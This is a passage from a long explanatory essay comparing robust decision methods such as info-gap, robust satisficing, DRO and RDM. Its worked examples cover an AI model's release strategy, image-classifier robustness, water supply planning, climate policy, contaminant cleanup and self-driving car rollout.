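The developer chooses limited release, whereas it chose broad release under info-gap robust satisficing with the same figure of 5.5. Limited release passes 5.5 sooner as misuse rises, but then exceeds it by much less. Long, Sim and Zhou cite Schwartz and colleagues, but across the two literatures "robust satisficing" can mean ranking options by either column. Operations researchers also use the older measure. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) describes work that fixes a cost target and looks for the largest uncertainty set for which the target is still met, which is essentially info-gap robustness under another name.

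To check the inequality for every distribution at once, the computer takes each past observation and finds the value of u that maximizes the loss minus k times the distance from that observation. If the average of these maximum values is no more than τ, the inequality holds for every distribution. For limited release with k = 1.75, the maximum occurs at u = 3 for every observation, and the average is exactly 5.5. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), the resulting problem is computationally equivalent to the corresponding DRO problem, so specifying a target instead of a radius does not make the problem harder to solve.

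### Which objections to info-gap survive

Sniedovich's charge that ĥ is a local measure applies less to k, because k also counts distant failures. A distant failure can change the ranking, but only if it is large enough to make up for its distance. With a best estimate of 1, policy A stayed within the limit from 0 to 2, and B did so from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 3 to 10. Suppose both exceed the limit by 1 wherever they fail. A's nearest failure is at a distance of 1 and B's at 0.5, so k is 1 for A and 2 for B. A still ranks first, although B is acceptable over far more of the range. But if A exceeded the limit by 27 at u = 10, a distance of 9, its k would be at least 3 and B would rank first, while A's ĥ would stay the same.

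The rule also takes account of how large a loss is, and it has no horizon to set. In practice, though, it tends to need some outer limit. Without the cap of 3 on misuse, k would be 8 for broad release and 2 for limited release at any target each option can meet, so the target would only rule options out. When Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) applied a similar rule to grocery stocks in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, they had to cap demand for each product in each store, and used the highest level on record.

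The analyst still has to choose a distance, and that choice can reverse the ranking of policies C and D, as it did with ĥ.

Data showing more misuse can also lead the developer to choose a broader release if the target stays fixed. With a target of 5.3, the developer chooses limited release. Suppose it then excludes a past release from its data, one where misuse was only 0.4 times the forecast, on the grounds that the model was much weaker. Average misuse in the remaining data is 1.2 times the forecast. Limited release now loses 5.4 on average, which misses the target, while broad release loses 3.6 and meets it, so the developer switches to broad release. This can happen because robust satisficing requires the average loss to meet the target under the reference distribution but allows it to exceed the target under other distributions.

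### When a radius and a target lead to the same decision

Zhao and colleagues compare both designs on one scale and show when they coincide. One of their examples can be read as a firm that makes x units of a good at a cost of x²/2 and sells them at an uncertain price, forecast to be 1. If the firm relies on the forecast, it makes 1 unit for a profit of 0.5. If it uses min-max to guard against price errors of up to 0.4, it makes 0.6 units. If it instead sets a target profit of 0.42 and minimizes k, it also makes 0.6 units, and k is 0.6.

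In general, they prove that a target between the two extremes has a matching radius if blends of any two options are available, the loss is convex (a blend's loss is never more than the weighted average of the two options' losses), only one objective is uncertain, and a technical duality condition holds. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* contains a similar proof, so its example of a satisficing solution that min-max never selects must break one of these conditions. A choice among three separate release options breaks the first condition unless the developer can divide users among them.

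The match also means that k is the rate at which guaranteed profit falls when the radius increases slightly from its matching value. The firm's guaranteed profit is 0.18 at a radius of 0.4 and about 0.174 at 0.41, a fall of roughly k (0.6) times the 0.01 increase in radius. A manager who finds this loss too large can lower the radius or, equivalently, tighten the target.

Under info-gap robustness, the firm should instead make about 0.92 units, because that keeps profit at 0.42 or more over the widest range of prices. It would then meet this target unless the price fell more than 8 percent. If it made 0.6 units, any fall in price would make it miss the target, but at a price of 0.5 it would earn 0.12, compared with 0.04 from making 0.92 units. Making 0.92 units therefore suits a firm that would go bankrupt if its profit fell below 0.42, while 0.6 suits one that only wants to avoid a large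 shortfall.

#### Setting the radius from past errors

Zhao and colleagues choose the radius by conformal prediction, which turns a forecaster's past errors into a margin with a known success rate. The analyst sets aside n past cases that the forecaster hasn't trained on, sorts the errors by size, and, for a success rate of α, takes the error in position (n + 1)α, rounded up. With 99 cases and a rate of 95 percent, that is the 95th smallest error. The next outcome will fall within this margin of its forecast at least 95 percent of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nothing sets it apart from them. Under the same condition, the satisficer's loss will stay within τ plus k times the margin at least as often.

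The developer has four past cases, with errors of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. For a coverage rate of 80 percent, the method sets the radius to the fourth-smallest error, 0.6, and min-max leads to limited release. For 95 percent, it would need a fifth error, which the developer doesn't have, so it returns an infinite radius. A finite radius at that rate would require at least 19 past cases. Even then, a model with a new capability is not exchangeable with models that lacked it, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to the most worrying kinds of misuse.

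### What the experiments found

Most of the early evidence came from the method's inventors. *Robust Conic Satisficing* reports that in Long, Sim and Zhou's numerical studies, the satisficing solutions as a family dominated those from robust optimization. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used real data on a portfolio of wines and on the pricing of several products. Compared with simply optimizing for a forecast, satisficing gave lower risk and a higher expected reward, though the higher reward depended heavily on choosing the targets well. The advantage was greatest when data were scarce. The claim that satisficing dominates robust optimization is hard to reconcile with later equivalence proofs. Where varying the radius in robust optimization generates the same solutions as varying the target in satisficing, neither family can dominate the other. Any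 advantage must then come from problems that don't meet the proofs' conditions, or from the target being easier to set than the radius.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gave the method its first statistical guarantees. It proved that, with high probability, the true expected loss of the chosen option is at most τ + k × e, where e measures how far the sample may be from the distribution that produced it. But e shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With m uncertain quantities (m ≥ 2), e is inversely proportional to the m-th root of the sample size, so halving it takes 4 times as much data for two quantities and about 1,000 times as much for ten.

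They also tested how much a badly chosen setting matters. They fitted a linear model to simulated data, then applied it to data in which the true relationship had shifted. At their best settings, the two methods had similar errors. When the settings were up to 15 percent off, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for DRO but only to 0.125 for satisficing. This supports the view that people can set a target more safely than a radius, though a 15 percent change in a radius isn't obviously comparable to a 15 percent change in a target.

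Two years later the same three researchers, now with Xiaojie Mao, pointed out a flaw in the 2024 guarantee: it only got worse as the target was relaxed, so it could not show any benefit from robustness. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived new bounds on the extra loss when the future distribution differs from the past one. Leaving out terms that the methods share or that shrink with more data, the bounds are:

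| Method | Cost of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize on past data | L × distance to the future distribution | 0 |
| DRO | L × the part of that distance outside the radius | grows with the radius |
| Satisficing | k × the whole distance | the slack in the target |

L is the most the loss can change per unit of u, and k is never larger than L. The slack is the gap between the target and the best average loss available on past data. DRO therefore removes the part of the shift it anticipated and counts the rest at the full rate L, while satisficing counts the whole shift at rate k.

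In their simplest example, the loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and z has always been 1. Optimizing on past data gives x = 1, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. Satisficing with a slack of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6 under satisficing and 0 under the other two methods. If z rises to 4, the loss is still 0.6 under satisficing but 3 under the other two. If z falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.8 under satisficing and 0.5 under the other two, so satisficing can do worse even when conditions change.

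Li and colleagues then simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. When both methods were given the size of the shift in demand but not its direction, DRO had lower losses overall across 500 random directions, and satisficing did worse than ignoring the shift. When they were given the direction but a size that was far too small, satisficing could do better if demand rose mainly for the product whose shortages cost more. If demand rose mainly for the other product, satisficing quickly got worse as the assumed shift grew. A test with ten stores gave similar results. Satisficing cost less than DRO when the planner had badly underestimated a rise in demand and early orders were cheap, but the advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed once the planner overestimated the rise.

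These results depend on how Li and colleagues turned the same information into a radius and a target, and a less generous target might have avoided satisficing's worst result. Still, as a rule of thumb, they favor satisficing in cases like the example, where the developer knows that more misuse is always worse and mainly fears that it has underestimated the amount.

The most realistic test used sales records from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. Zhao and colleagues forecast a week of demand for 500 combinations of store and product, calibrated the margin on several thousand others, and multiplied actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4. At a 90 percent success rate, the best min-max version cost 7.7 percent less than ordering to the forecast and about 20 percent less than a robust method based on similar past cases. Part of the gain over the forecast was expected, because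 the random factors raised demand by 10 percent on average and the forecast didn't account for this. In a separate problem without an upward shift in demand, choosing items of uncertain value within a budget, min-max achieved almost the same value as relying on the forecast (about 1,310 against 1,311).

For the target-first design, the study compared two kinds of satisficing, one measuring distance from the current forecast and the other from the historical distribution. The forecast version had a solution at a given target in more cases, and its costs were lower where both had one. The study set each target at 5 to 40 percent above the cost of ordering with perfect foresight, which no manager could calculate beforehand. It did not compare the radius-first and target-first designs on the grocery data, so it gives little evidence about which a grocer should use.

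### Image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers use both rules under other names. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the developer fixes a maximum size for the change, which is the horizon h0, then searches within that limit for the change that most increases the classifier's error on each training image, and adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated this as a min-max problem in 2018.

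A certified radius is the distance within which no change to a particular image can alter the label a classifier gives it. It is ĥ, with the original image as the best estimate and the correct label as the requirement. Suppose a classifier multiplies two pixel values by 3 and 4, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one photograph the total is 2. The most damaging change of length h lowers the total by 5h, because the vector (3, 4) has length 5. As with the release options, robustness is the margin (2) divided by the sensitivity (5), which gives a certified radius of 0.4.

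Large networks are too complicated for that calculation. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter got round this by classifying many copies of the image with random noise added and taking the most common label. The larger the share of copies that get that label, the larger the radius they can guarantee. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 84 percent of the copies get the same label, the radius is about 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could guarantee a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of images.

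Adversarial training usually produces higher figures than certification, but without a guarantee. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against a standard collection of attacks that could change each color value by about 3 percent of its range. That is the share of images that passed a robust feasibility test against those attacks. A stronger attack could find failures that these missed and lower the figure, whereas no attack can lower a certified figure. Both kinds of figure depend on the chosen distance, and a classifier that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail if someone rotates the picture.

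*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the radius idea to expensive experiments, such as the search for a new material. The method looks for the recipe that allows the largest errors in following it while still keeping the result above a threshold, rather than the recipe with the best result. A recipe for a very good material is of limited use if a small error in measuring an ingredient ruins it.

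### Agents that plan for the worst

Researchers have also built these rules into reinforcement learning agents, programs that use rewards to learn which actions to take. Li, Xu and Zhan mention two satisficing versions from 2023, each of which outperformed a worst-case counterpart in its creators' experiments.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests the worst-case rule itself by comparing an infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory from AI safety research in which an agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the action with the best worst-case expected reward. Ordinary Bayesian agents start from a prior (a set of initial probabilities) and update it as evidence comes in.

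The task was a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One lever gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, pulling the better lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 units. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world.

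| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is measured here against an agent that knew which world it was in. The worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution greatly increased its regret. An agent would accumulate a regret of 39.6 by pulling the worse lever 99 times.

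The title claims more than this supports, because the losing agent was wrong by a factor of 99. The regret figures imply that each pull of the better lever adds 9.6 to regret in a risky world, while each pull of the worse one adds 0.4 in a safe world. A Bayesian agent should therefore avoid the better lever whenever it puts the chance of a risky world above about 4 percent, ignoring what it might learn by experimenting. An agent that split its prior evenly between the two worlds would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one.

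Aryal and colleagues concede a similar point about a second task, in which an unknown mechanism could reset each lever's chance of a reward on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, and so does a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior. The worst-case agent keeps doing this however often the first lever produces a reward. That makes sense if an adversary controls the levers and wants to lure the agent into switching, but otherwise the agent is ignoring evidence it could have used.

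## What happened when engineers and policy analysts used these rules?

Analysts have applied robust methods to climate policy, water supply, pollution and endangered species. In several cases they ran two methods on the same problem, which shows how much the advice depends on the method.

### Climate policy

Robalino and Lempert used RDM to study carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Economists usually recommend a tax alone, because it lets firms find the cheapest way to cut emissions. But whether a tax is enough depends on how quickly new technologies spread, which is very hard to predict. In their model, many firms with different expectations about costs chose among energy technologies and learned from firms that had already tried them. The policies could also change over time, for example by ending a subsidy once it had clearly succeeded or failed.

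They then calculated each policy's regret under all 1,611 combinations of assumptions. A policy can have low regret in every future without being the best in any of them. In an invented example, a tax loses 10 if clean technology stays expensive and 30 if it quickly becomes cheap. A subsidy loses 20 and 18 in those two futures, and a mix of the two policies loses 12 and 21. The mix is second best in both futures, but its largest regret is only 3, compared with 12 for the tax and 10 for the subsidy.

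In Robalino and Lempert's model, the mix had low regret across a wide range of futures. The tax alone did better mainly when firms were very similar and learned little from each other. This finding is more useful than a bare recommendation because a government can check how firms in its own economy behave.

#### Two methods on one climate model

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used both RDM and info-gap to compare possible paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Lempert had helped develop RDM, and Jim Hall had already applied info-gap to flood risk, so neither method was disadvantaged by a lack of experienced users.

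One study used a version of DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, that allowed for a costly collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation if carbon dioxide passed some unknown level. Sniedovich, who reviewed a draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, reports that it compared four strategies across 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain quantities.

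The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues attribute the differences to the order in which each method carries out its analysis, how it treats losses and gains, and how it uses vague information about probabilities. For instance, a missed gain adds to a strategy's regret just as a loss does, whereas info-gap measures windfalls separately.

The draft stated that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarize trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich thought this misrepresented info-gap, and quoted Ben-Haim and several other users who tell decision makers to choose the most robust option. He is right about the theory, but the draft probably describes more accurately what a policy analyst does with robustness curves. This may help explain why the recommendations were so close, since people who weigh the trade-offs themselves will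 often reach similar conclusions from two methods that display much the same information.

Sniedovich also asked why anyone would search outward from an estimate when there were only 2,662 futures. Testing four strategies across those futures gives 10,648 results, and a computer can check them all. This is a fair objection to the info-gap half of the study, but the RDM half didn't depend on searching around one estimate. He also complained that nobody could check the results, because the draft didn't specify how the model turned each future into a score. Hall replied that a computer program described elsewhere produced the scores.

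Hall's earlier work on floods shows how users adapt a theory to make sense of it. In a 2009 paper, Hall and a co-author assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This is a sensible assumption for a flood engineer, but it is information about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, compared three decision criteria on the same modified version of DICE. The more robust strategies cut emissions more in the early years. Different criteria are most likely to favor the same strategy when one danger dominates the model and one action protects against it, as early cuts protect against a threshold. If the main uncertainty were the cost of the cuts, a rapid early program might be the option that could go badly wrong, and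 a robust rule could favor a slower start.

### Water for London and Sussex

Every five years, each British water company publishes a water supply plan that usually covers 25 years. The company makes a best estimate of supply and demand, looks for the cheapest way to keep them in balance, and adds a safety margin called target headroom, which it calculates by assigning a probability distribution to each source of uncertainty. Korteling (2015), in *A Robustness Assessment Methodology for Water Resources Planning under Severe Uncertainty*, used info-gap to look at larger errors than headroom covers. Some options that did worse at low uncertainty did better at high uncertainty, so the options' robustness curves crossed. A company that stopped at the headroom calculation would not have seen this.

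Researchers have twice compared planning methods on the Thames basin, which supplies London. In 2013, Evgenii Matrosov, Ashley Woods and Julien Harou applied RDM and info-gap to 20 possible combinations of new water sources. River flows, demand and energy prices were uncertain, and the plans had to do well on several measures, including reliability, cost and the effect on rivers. At first the two methods led to different recommendations.

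One reason is that an info-gap analyst judges each plan by the worst case at each horizon (and, for windfalls, the best case), while an RDM analyst samples bad, ordinary and good futures. Another is that the info-gap analysis moved all the uncertain quantities away from their estimates in step, so it skipped many combinations, such as a large rise in demand with only a slight fall in river flow. Matrosov, Woods and Harou concluded that the methods work better together, because each can reveal how the other has skewed the result.

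*Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) compared RDM with economic optimization on the same river system. This comparison is closer to the choice a water company faces, because the industry's standard method is to find the cheapest plan.

#### Sussex North

The most detailed comparison concerns a smaller area south of London, which the Environment Agency had classed as under serious water stress. In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues simulated the area's water supply day by day over 50 years. The options included a reservoir, desalination plants, a plant to re-use treated sewage, and new places to take water from rivers. Each could begin operating on one of five dates, ten years apart.

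They combined 72 river-flow scenarios with four demand scenarios, making 288 futures. They produced the flows by cutting the historical record into three-month blocks, reshuffling the blocks into new sequences of wet and dry seasons, and then applying projected changes in climate. The demand scenarios depended mainly on how well a new household water metering program worked.

For the threshold, they measured how the existing system would have performed over the previous 50 years. There would have been 20 days when the last reservoir was below its minimum level, with a combined shortfall of 388 million liters. They multiplied the share of days with a shortfall by the total shortfall:

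(20 / 18,263) × 388 = 0.425

A plan was acceptable in a given future if its score was no more than 0.425. The reasoning was that customers had accepted this level of service in the past. The threshold therefore has a basis outside the analysis, unlike many others in this literature. But the score doesn't show how severe a shortage is. Forty days with a combined shortfall of 194 million liters would get the same score, and customers might not consider that the same service.

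Roach and colleagues compared info-gap with a method they call robust optimization, which searches for plans that are acceptable in the largest share of the 288 futures at each level of cost. Despite its name, this method is a form of satisficing rather than min-max. The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best plans and changes them at random.

They also used an unusual info-gap method to score 28,000 randomly generated plans. They ranked the flow and demand scenarios by severity, started at the median of each, and spread outward to neighboring futures for as long as each plan remained acceptable. A plan's score was the number of acceptable futures reached this way, whereas Ben-Haim's ĥ would be the distance to the first failure.

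| | Counting all acceptable futures | Spreading out from the median | The company's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large scheme | Sewage re-use plant | New reservoir, from 2015 | River Arun intake, in use by 2015 |
| Later additions | Coastal aquifer storage, River Adur intake, or both | Less need for additions | Reservoir pipeline 2018, aquifer storage 2020, sewage re-use 2026 |
| In every efficient plan above 60% robustness | River Arun intake and reservoir pipeline | River Arun intake and reservoir pipeline | Includes both |

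The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. The reservoir would supply 26 million liters a day and cost £47.8 million to build. The re-use plant and the aquifer storage would together supply 24 million liters a day for £47.5 million, but the company could build the aquifer storage later. Delaying its £10.8 million cost by 20 years would reduce the present value of that cost to about £6 million at the study's 3 percent discount rate.

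The reservoir did well in the info-gap analysis because of what Roach and colleagues call blocking. They had ranked the flow scenarios by how badly the existing system coped with them, but a plan can fail in a scenario ranked milder than one it would survive. For example, the milder scenario might have its worst drought before the plan's new sources are ready. The search stops at that failure and never reaches the more severe scenario. A large reservoir built at the start avoids such failures.

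This explains the result, but it also shows that the cost comparison means less than it seems to. This form of info-gap counts only the acceptable futures its search reaches from the median, so it can never score a plan higher than a full count does. If a plan is acceptable in 200 of the 288 futures, a full count gives it 69 percent. If the search reaches only 120 of those 200, info-gap gives it 42 percent. Info-gap will therefore look at least as expensive for any given percentage. A company that wanted 80 percent on one measure would have no reason to insist on 80 percent on the other.

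A fairer test would compare equal-cost plans from each method in futures that neither method had used. Roach and colleagues didn't do this, so we can't tell from their study which method chooses better plans. Their results do show that the info-gap version gives little help to a company with a small budget. A plan costing more than £60 million scored only 2 percent, because several difficult futures happened to lie next to the median.

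They also tried starting from more severe and less severe futures. This made little difference to the plans with high scores, but that is little reassurance for anyone relying on a poor estimate, because their version of info-gap makes the result almost automatic. If one connected block of acceptable futures contains both starting points, the search should cover the same block from either. Ben-Haim's ĥ would still change, because moving the starting point changes its distance from the nearest failure.

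### When different measures give different rankings

Jonathan Herman and colleagues studied the problem more widely in 2015, using water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They varied how the analyst produced the options, sampled the futures and defined robustness, and found that these choices led to substantially different plans. They advised analysts to search for options rather than start from a short list, and to find out which uncertainties matter rather than assume they know. To measure robustness, they favored asking the people affected what they need on several criteria, then counting the futures in which a plan meets all of those needs.

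To measure robustness, an analyst has to decide what to record in each future (the loss, the regret, or only whether the plan passes), which futures to include, and how to combine the results into one score. In the Sussex study, both methods recorded a pass or a fail against the same limit and added up the passes. They differed only in which futures they included, and that was enough to change the recommendation from a sewage plant to a reservoir. Hall and colleagues' two methods differed on more of these choices but gave more similar advice. The options also matter, since an option that does better than the others in nearly every future will rank first on almost any measure.

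Even with one measure, the ranking can depend on how many scenarios of each type the analyst includes. In an invented example, a water company uses the same 72 flow scenarios and four demand scenarios, two with low demand and two with high demand. Plan P passes in all 72 flow scenarios when demand is low, but in only 30 when demand is high. Plan Q passes in 48 at either demand level.

| Demand scenarios included | Plan P | Plan Q |
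|---|---|---|
| Two low, two high | 204 of 288 (71%) | 192 of 288 (67%) |
| One low, two high | 132 of 216 (61%) | 144 of 216 (67%) |

The company prefers P with four demand scenarios and Q with three. If the two low-demand scenarios were nearly identical, few people would have noticed that one was missing. An analyst who counts futures therefore needs to justify the choice of futures. Having used all the available projections is a weak justification, because their availability depends on what researchers happened to fund and run. The Sussex flows, for instance, all came from one global emissions scenario.

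### Cleaning up a contaminated site

The water studies used lists of futures, but *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applied info-gap in its original continuous form to a case based on a site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In this case, a contaminant has spilled on the ground above an aquifer that supplies a town. Digging up more of the contaminant reduces how much reaches the water, but digging is expensive and may expose workers.

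Let r be the share of the contaminant removed. The uncertain quantity u is the curve of contaminant flow into the aquifer over time. The best estimate starts at 1,000(1 − r) kilograms a year for each meter of the aquifer's depth and falls by about 5 percent a year. The actual flow could be quite different because it depends on future rain and melting snow. The loss is the contaminant's concentration at a checkpoint 20 meters away, and the critical loss Gc is 25 kilograms per cubic meter.

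To define the horizon, Harp and Vesselinov compare the squared error, added up over time, with the squared estimate:

U(h) contains every u with ∫ (u − ũ)² dt ≤ h² ∫ ũ² dt

This set contains steady errors, a single huge surge, or many small ones, as long as their total squared size is within the limit.

The concentration at any time is a weighted sum of earlier flows. The weights w depend on how long the contaminant takes to travel and how much of it breaks down on the way. A standard result, the Schwarz inequality, gives the most that an error of a given size can add to such a sum. Robustness at time t is then the familiar ratio of margin to sensitivity:

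ĥ(r,t) = (Gc − predicted concentration) / √(∫ ũ² dt × ∫ w² dt)

The concentration has to stay within the limit at all times, so the option's overall robustness is the lowest value of ĥ(r,t).

By their figures, the predicted concentration exceeds the limit if the laboratory removes less than about 4 percent of the contaminant. Removing 6 percent gives a robustness of 0.01, and removing half gives 0.39. They describe the last figure as tolerating an error of about 39 percent, but this applies to the most damaging pattern in the set, in which the extra contaminant arrives in a surge timed to reach the checkpoint all at once. If the actual flow were instead higher than the estimate by the same proportion throughout, the concentration would rise by that proportion too. With half the contaminant removed, the predicted peak would be about 13, so a steady error would have to exceed 90 percent to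 break the limit. Whether the laboratory should plan for a surge depends on how storms behave in the area, which the calculation doesn't include.

They also calculated that the laboratory would have to remove about 76 percent to reach a more ambitious target of 5 at the best estimate. This is inconsistent with the figure of 4 percent. Concentration is proportional to the amount left behind, so if leaving 96 percent gives a predicted peak of 25, leaving 24 percent gives about 6. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and anyone planning a real clean-up would need to redo the calculation.

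Harp and Vesselinov suggest removing between 10 and 75 percent if the decision makers can accept more risk, and more than 75 percent if they can't. These ranges are too wide to guide the decision much. Removing more always increases robustness, so the laboratory can't choose a stopping point without knowing the cost, which the example leaves out. Harp and Vesselinov expect the cost to rise sharply as the share removed increases, and recommend plotting robustness against it. That plot would be useful because it would show roughly where extra digging starts to add little protection for the money.

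### The Sumatran rhino

Conservation biologists adopted info-gap early. In one of their best-known examples, a 2005 study, Helen Regan and colleagues revisited an earlier analysis that had used expected utility to compare ways of managing the Sumatran rhino. For a rare animal in dense forest, both the probabilities and the values in such an analysis come largely from expert judgment.

Regan and colleagues tested how far the probabilities and values could move from their estimates before the preferred option changed. They found that accounting for these errors could lead to a different management decision. This is a sensible test of the earlier analysis, because the experts should know, before any rhinos are moved, whether a small error in one probability would change the recommendation.

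Sniedovich lists the rhino study among the info-gap publications for review. His objection to searching only around an estimate matters most when analysts use robustness to choose an option. In a 2006 paper that he quotes, Regan and three colleagues wrote that the best decision is the one most robust to uncertainty.

The objection is easier to deal with in the rhino problem than in most others. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the range of possible errors is limited, and an analyst could work out which option is best at each point in that range. Biologists could then debate which part of the range applies. They could probably rule out some parts easily, such as those where an untried breeding method almost never fails.

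### Did anyone make better decisions?

These studies show that trained analysts can apply the methods to complicated problems. There is less evidence about whether the analyses changed what organizations did, and even less about whether those changes turned out well.

People have used these methods on real decisions. RAND's analysts, for example, have applied RDM to the plans of water agencies in the American West. But researchers often choose the problem themselves and publish the answer in a journal, where the people in charge may never see it. Dobson, in *Uncertainty in modelling and optimising operations of reservoir systems*, calls the extent to which practitioners use optimization to run reservoirs "largely unknown", although researchers have long worked on it. Robust methods are a newer and more specialized branch of this work.

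*Decision Making Methods for Water Resources Management Under Deep Uncertainty* (Roach, 2016) reports that Britain's new water industry guidance that year kept the older method, a best estimate with a safety margin, as the benchmark. The guidance also described several newer methods that improved on it, which companies could add if they wished.

Roach gives reasons that have more to do with publicity and regulation than with mathematics. Water companies tend to judge success by the absence of public attention, so they prefer small schemes and steady maintenance to large projects. Regulators also demand strong proof that an investment is necessary. A robust plan often requires a company to spend money now to prepare for a shortage that may never come. If it doesn't come, the new reservoir looks like a waste, and the company has to justify it to the customers whose bills paid for it.

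Southern Water, which supplies the area in the Sussex study, made its plans with the industry's usual approach before the comparison appeared, so the study is not evidence that a robust method changed a decision. The company had already built the river intake that both methods favored, and it planned to build three other schemes that they often selected. The overlap suggests that these schemes are good value under almost any method.

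Both methods called for more water, and earlier, than the company planned. But the study looked 50 years ahead, while companies normally look 25 years ahead, and a longer horizon gives an early investment more time to pay off. The result therefore doesn't prove that the company was wrong. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the horizon would require running the company's usual method over 50 years, or the robust methods over 25.

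None of these studies tracks how a decision turned out, and RDM's developers still list a fuller evaluation of its effects as future work. This is partly because a plan written in 2015 for the next 50 years can't have a final result yet. But even a complete record would be hard to interpret. A large reservoir in Sussex will look wise if there is a terrible drought before 2065 and wasteful if there is no serious one, but neither outcome would show whether it was a reasonable precaution in 2015 or whether the method that recommended it was good.

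Analysts would learn more from many decisions than from one, and they could use past data instead of waiting for new outcomes. They could give each method only the information that planners had in 1975, have it choose schemes for several regions, and simulate how those schemes would have performed under the river flows and demand that followed. Roach and colleagues already had a simulator that could replay 50 years of historical flows in Sussex, and they used it to set their threshold. The main obstacle would be hindsight, because the analysts would have to draw up the list of futures without using what they know about the droughts that came.

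## How safe should self-driving cars be before release?

Unlike the developer in the earlier examples, a regulator deciding when to allow self-driving cars knows roughly how much harm a delay would do. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error plays a part in over 90 percent of crashes. In 2017, RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many people would die if automated cars went on sale once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. It argued against waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

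### The model and its 500 futures

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that estimates each year's deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies the inputs: how fast travel would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars will become, when automated cars arrive and how widely they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded. As in RDM, the researchers varied these inputs rather than predicting them, and they looked at 500 futures.

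Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any condition the report explored. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. For the short term, Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the report as finding that early release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions". An exception could arise if automated cars made travel so easy that people did much more of it. If the cars are 10 percent safer per mile but their owners travel 20 percent further, deaths rise by 8 percent.

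RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. Most buyers are wary, so the cars take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles driven, but by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and account for 80 percent of miles within 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

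Kalra and Groves explain that the cars' software learns from experience on the road. Small test fleets with safety drivers cover few miles, so their software improves slowly. Cars in wide use would improve faster, and adoption would also start 20 years earlier.

Most of the 1.1 million lives saved come from improvement after release, as a rough calculation shows. If the early cars took over 80 percent of all driving on their first day but never became more than 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent 8 percent of deaths. That is about 3,000 a year at the 2016 level, or 150,000 over 50 years.

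### Applying the rules

If the loss is total road deaths over the long term, early release never has a greater loss than waiting in any of the 500 futures, so no rule can rank it lower. Its regret relative to waiting is zero in every future, while the regret of waiting is 520,000 deaths in RAND's worked example. Its largest loss can't be greater than that of waiting, so min-max doesn't favor waiting. Robust satisficing doesn't favor waiting either, because early release meets any limit on deaths in every future where waiting meets it.

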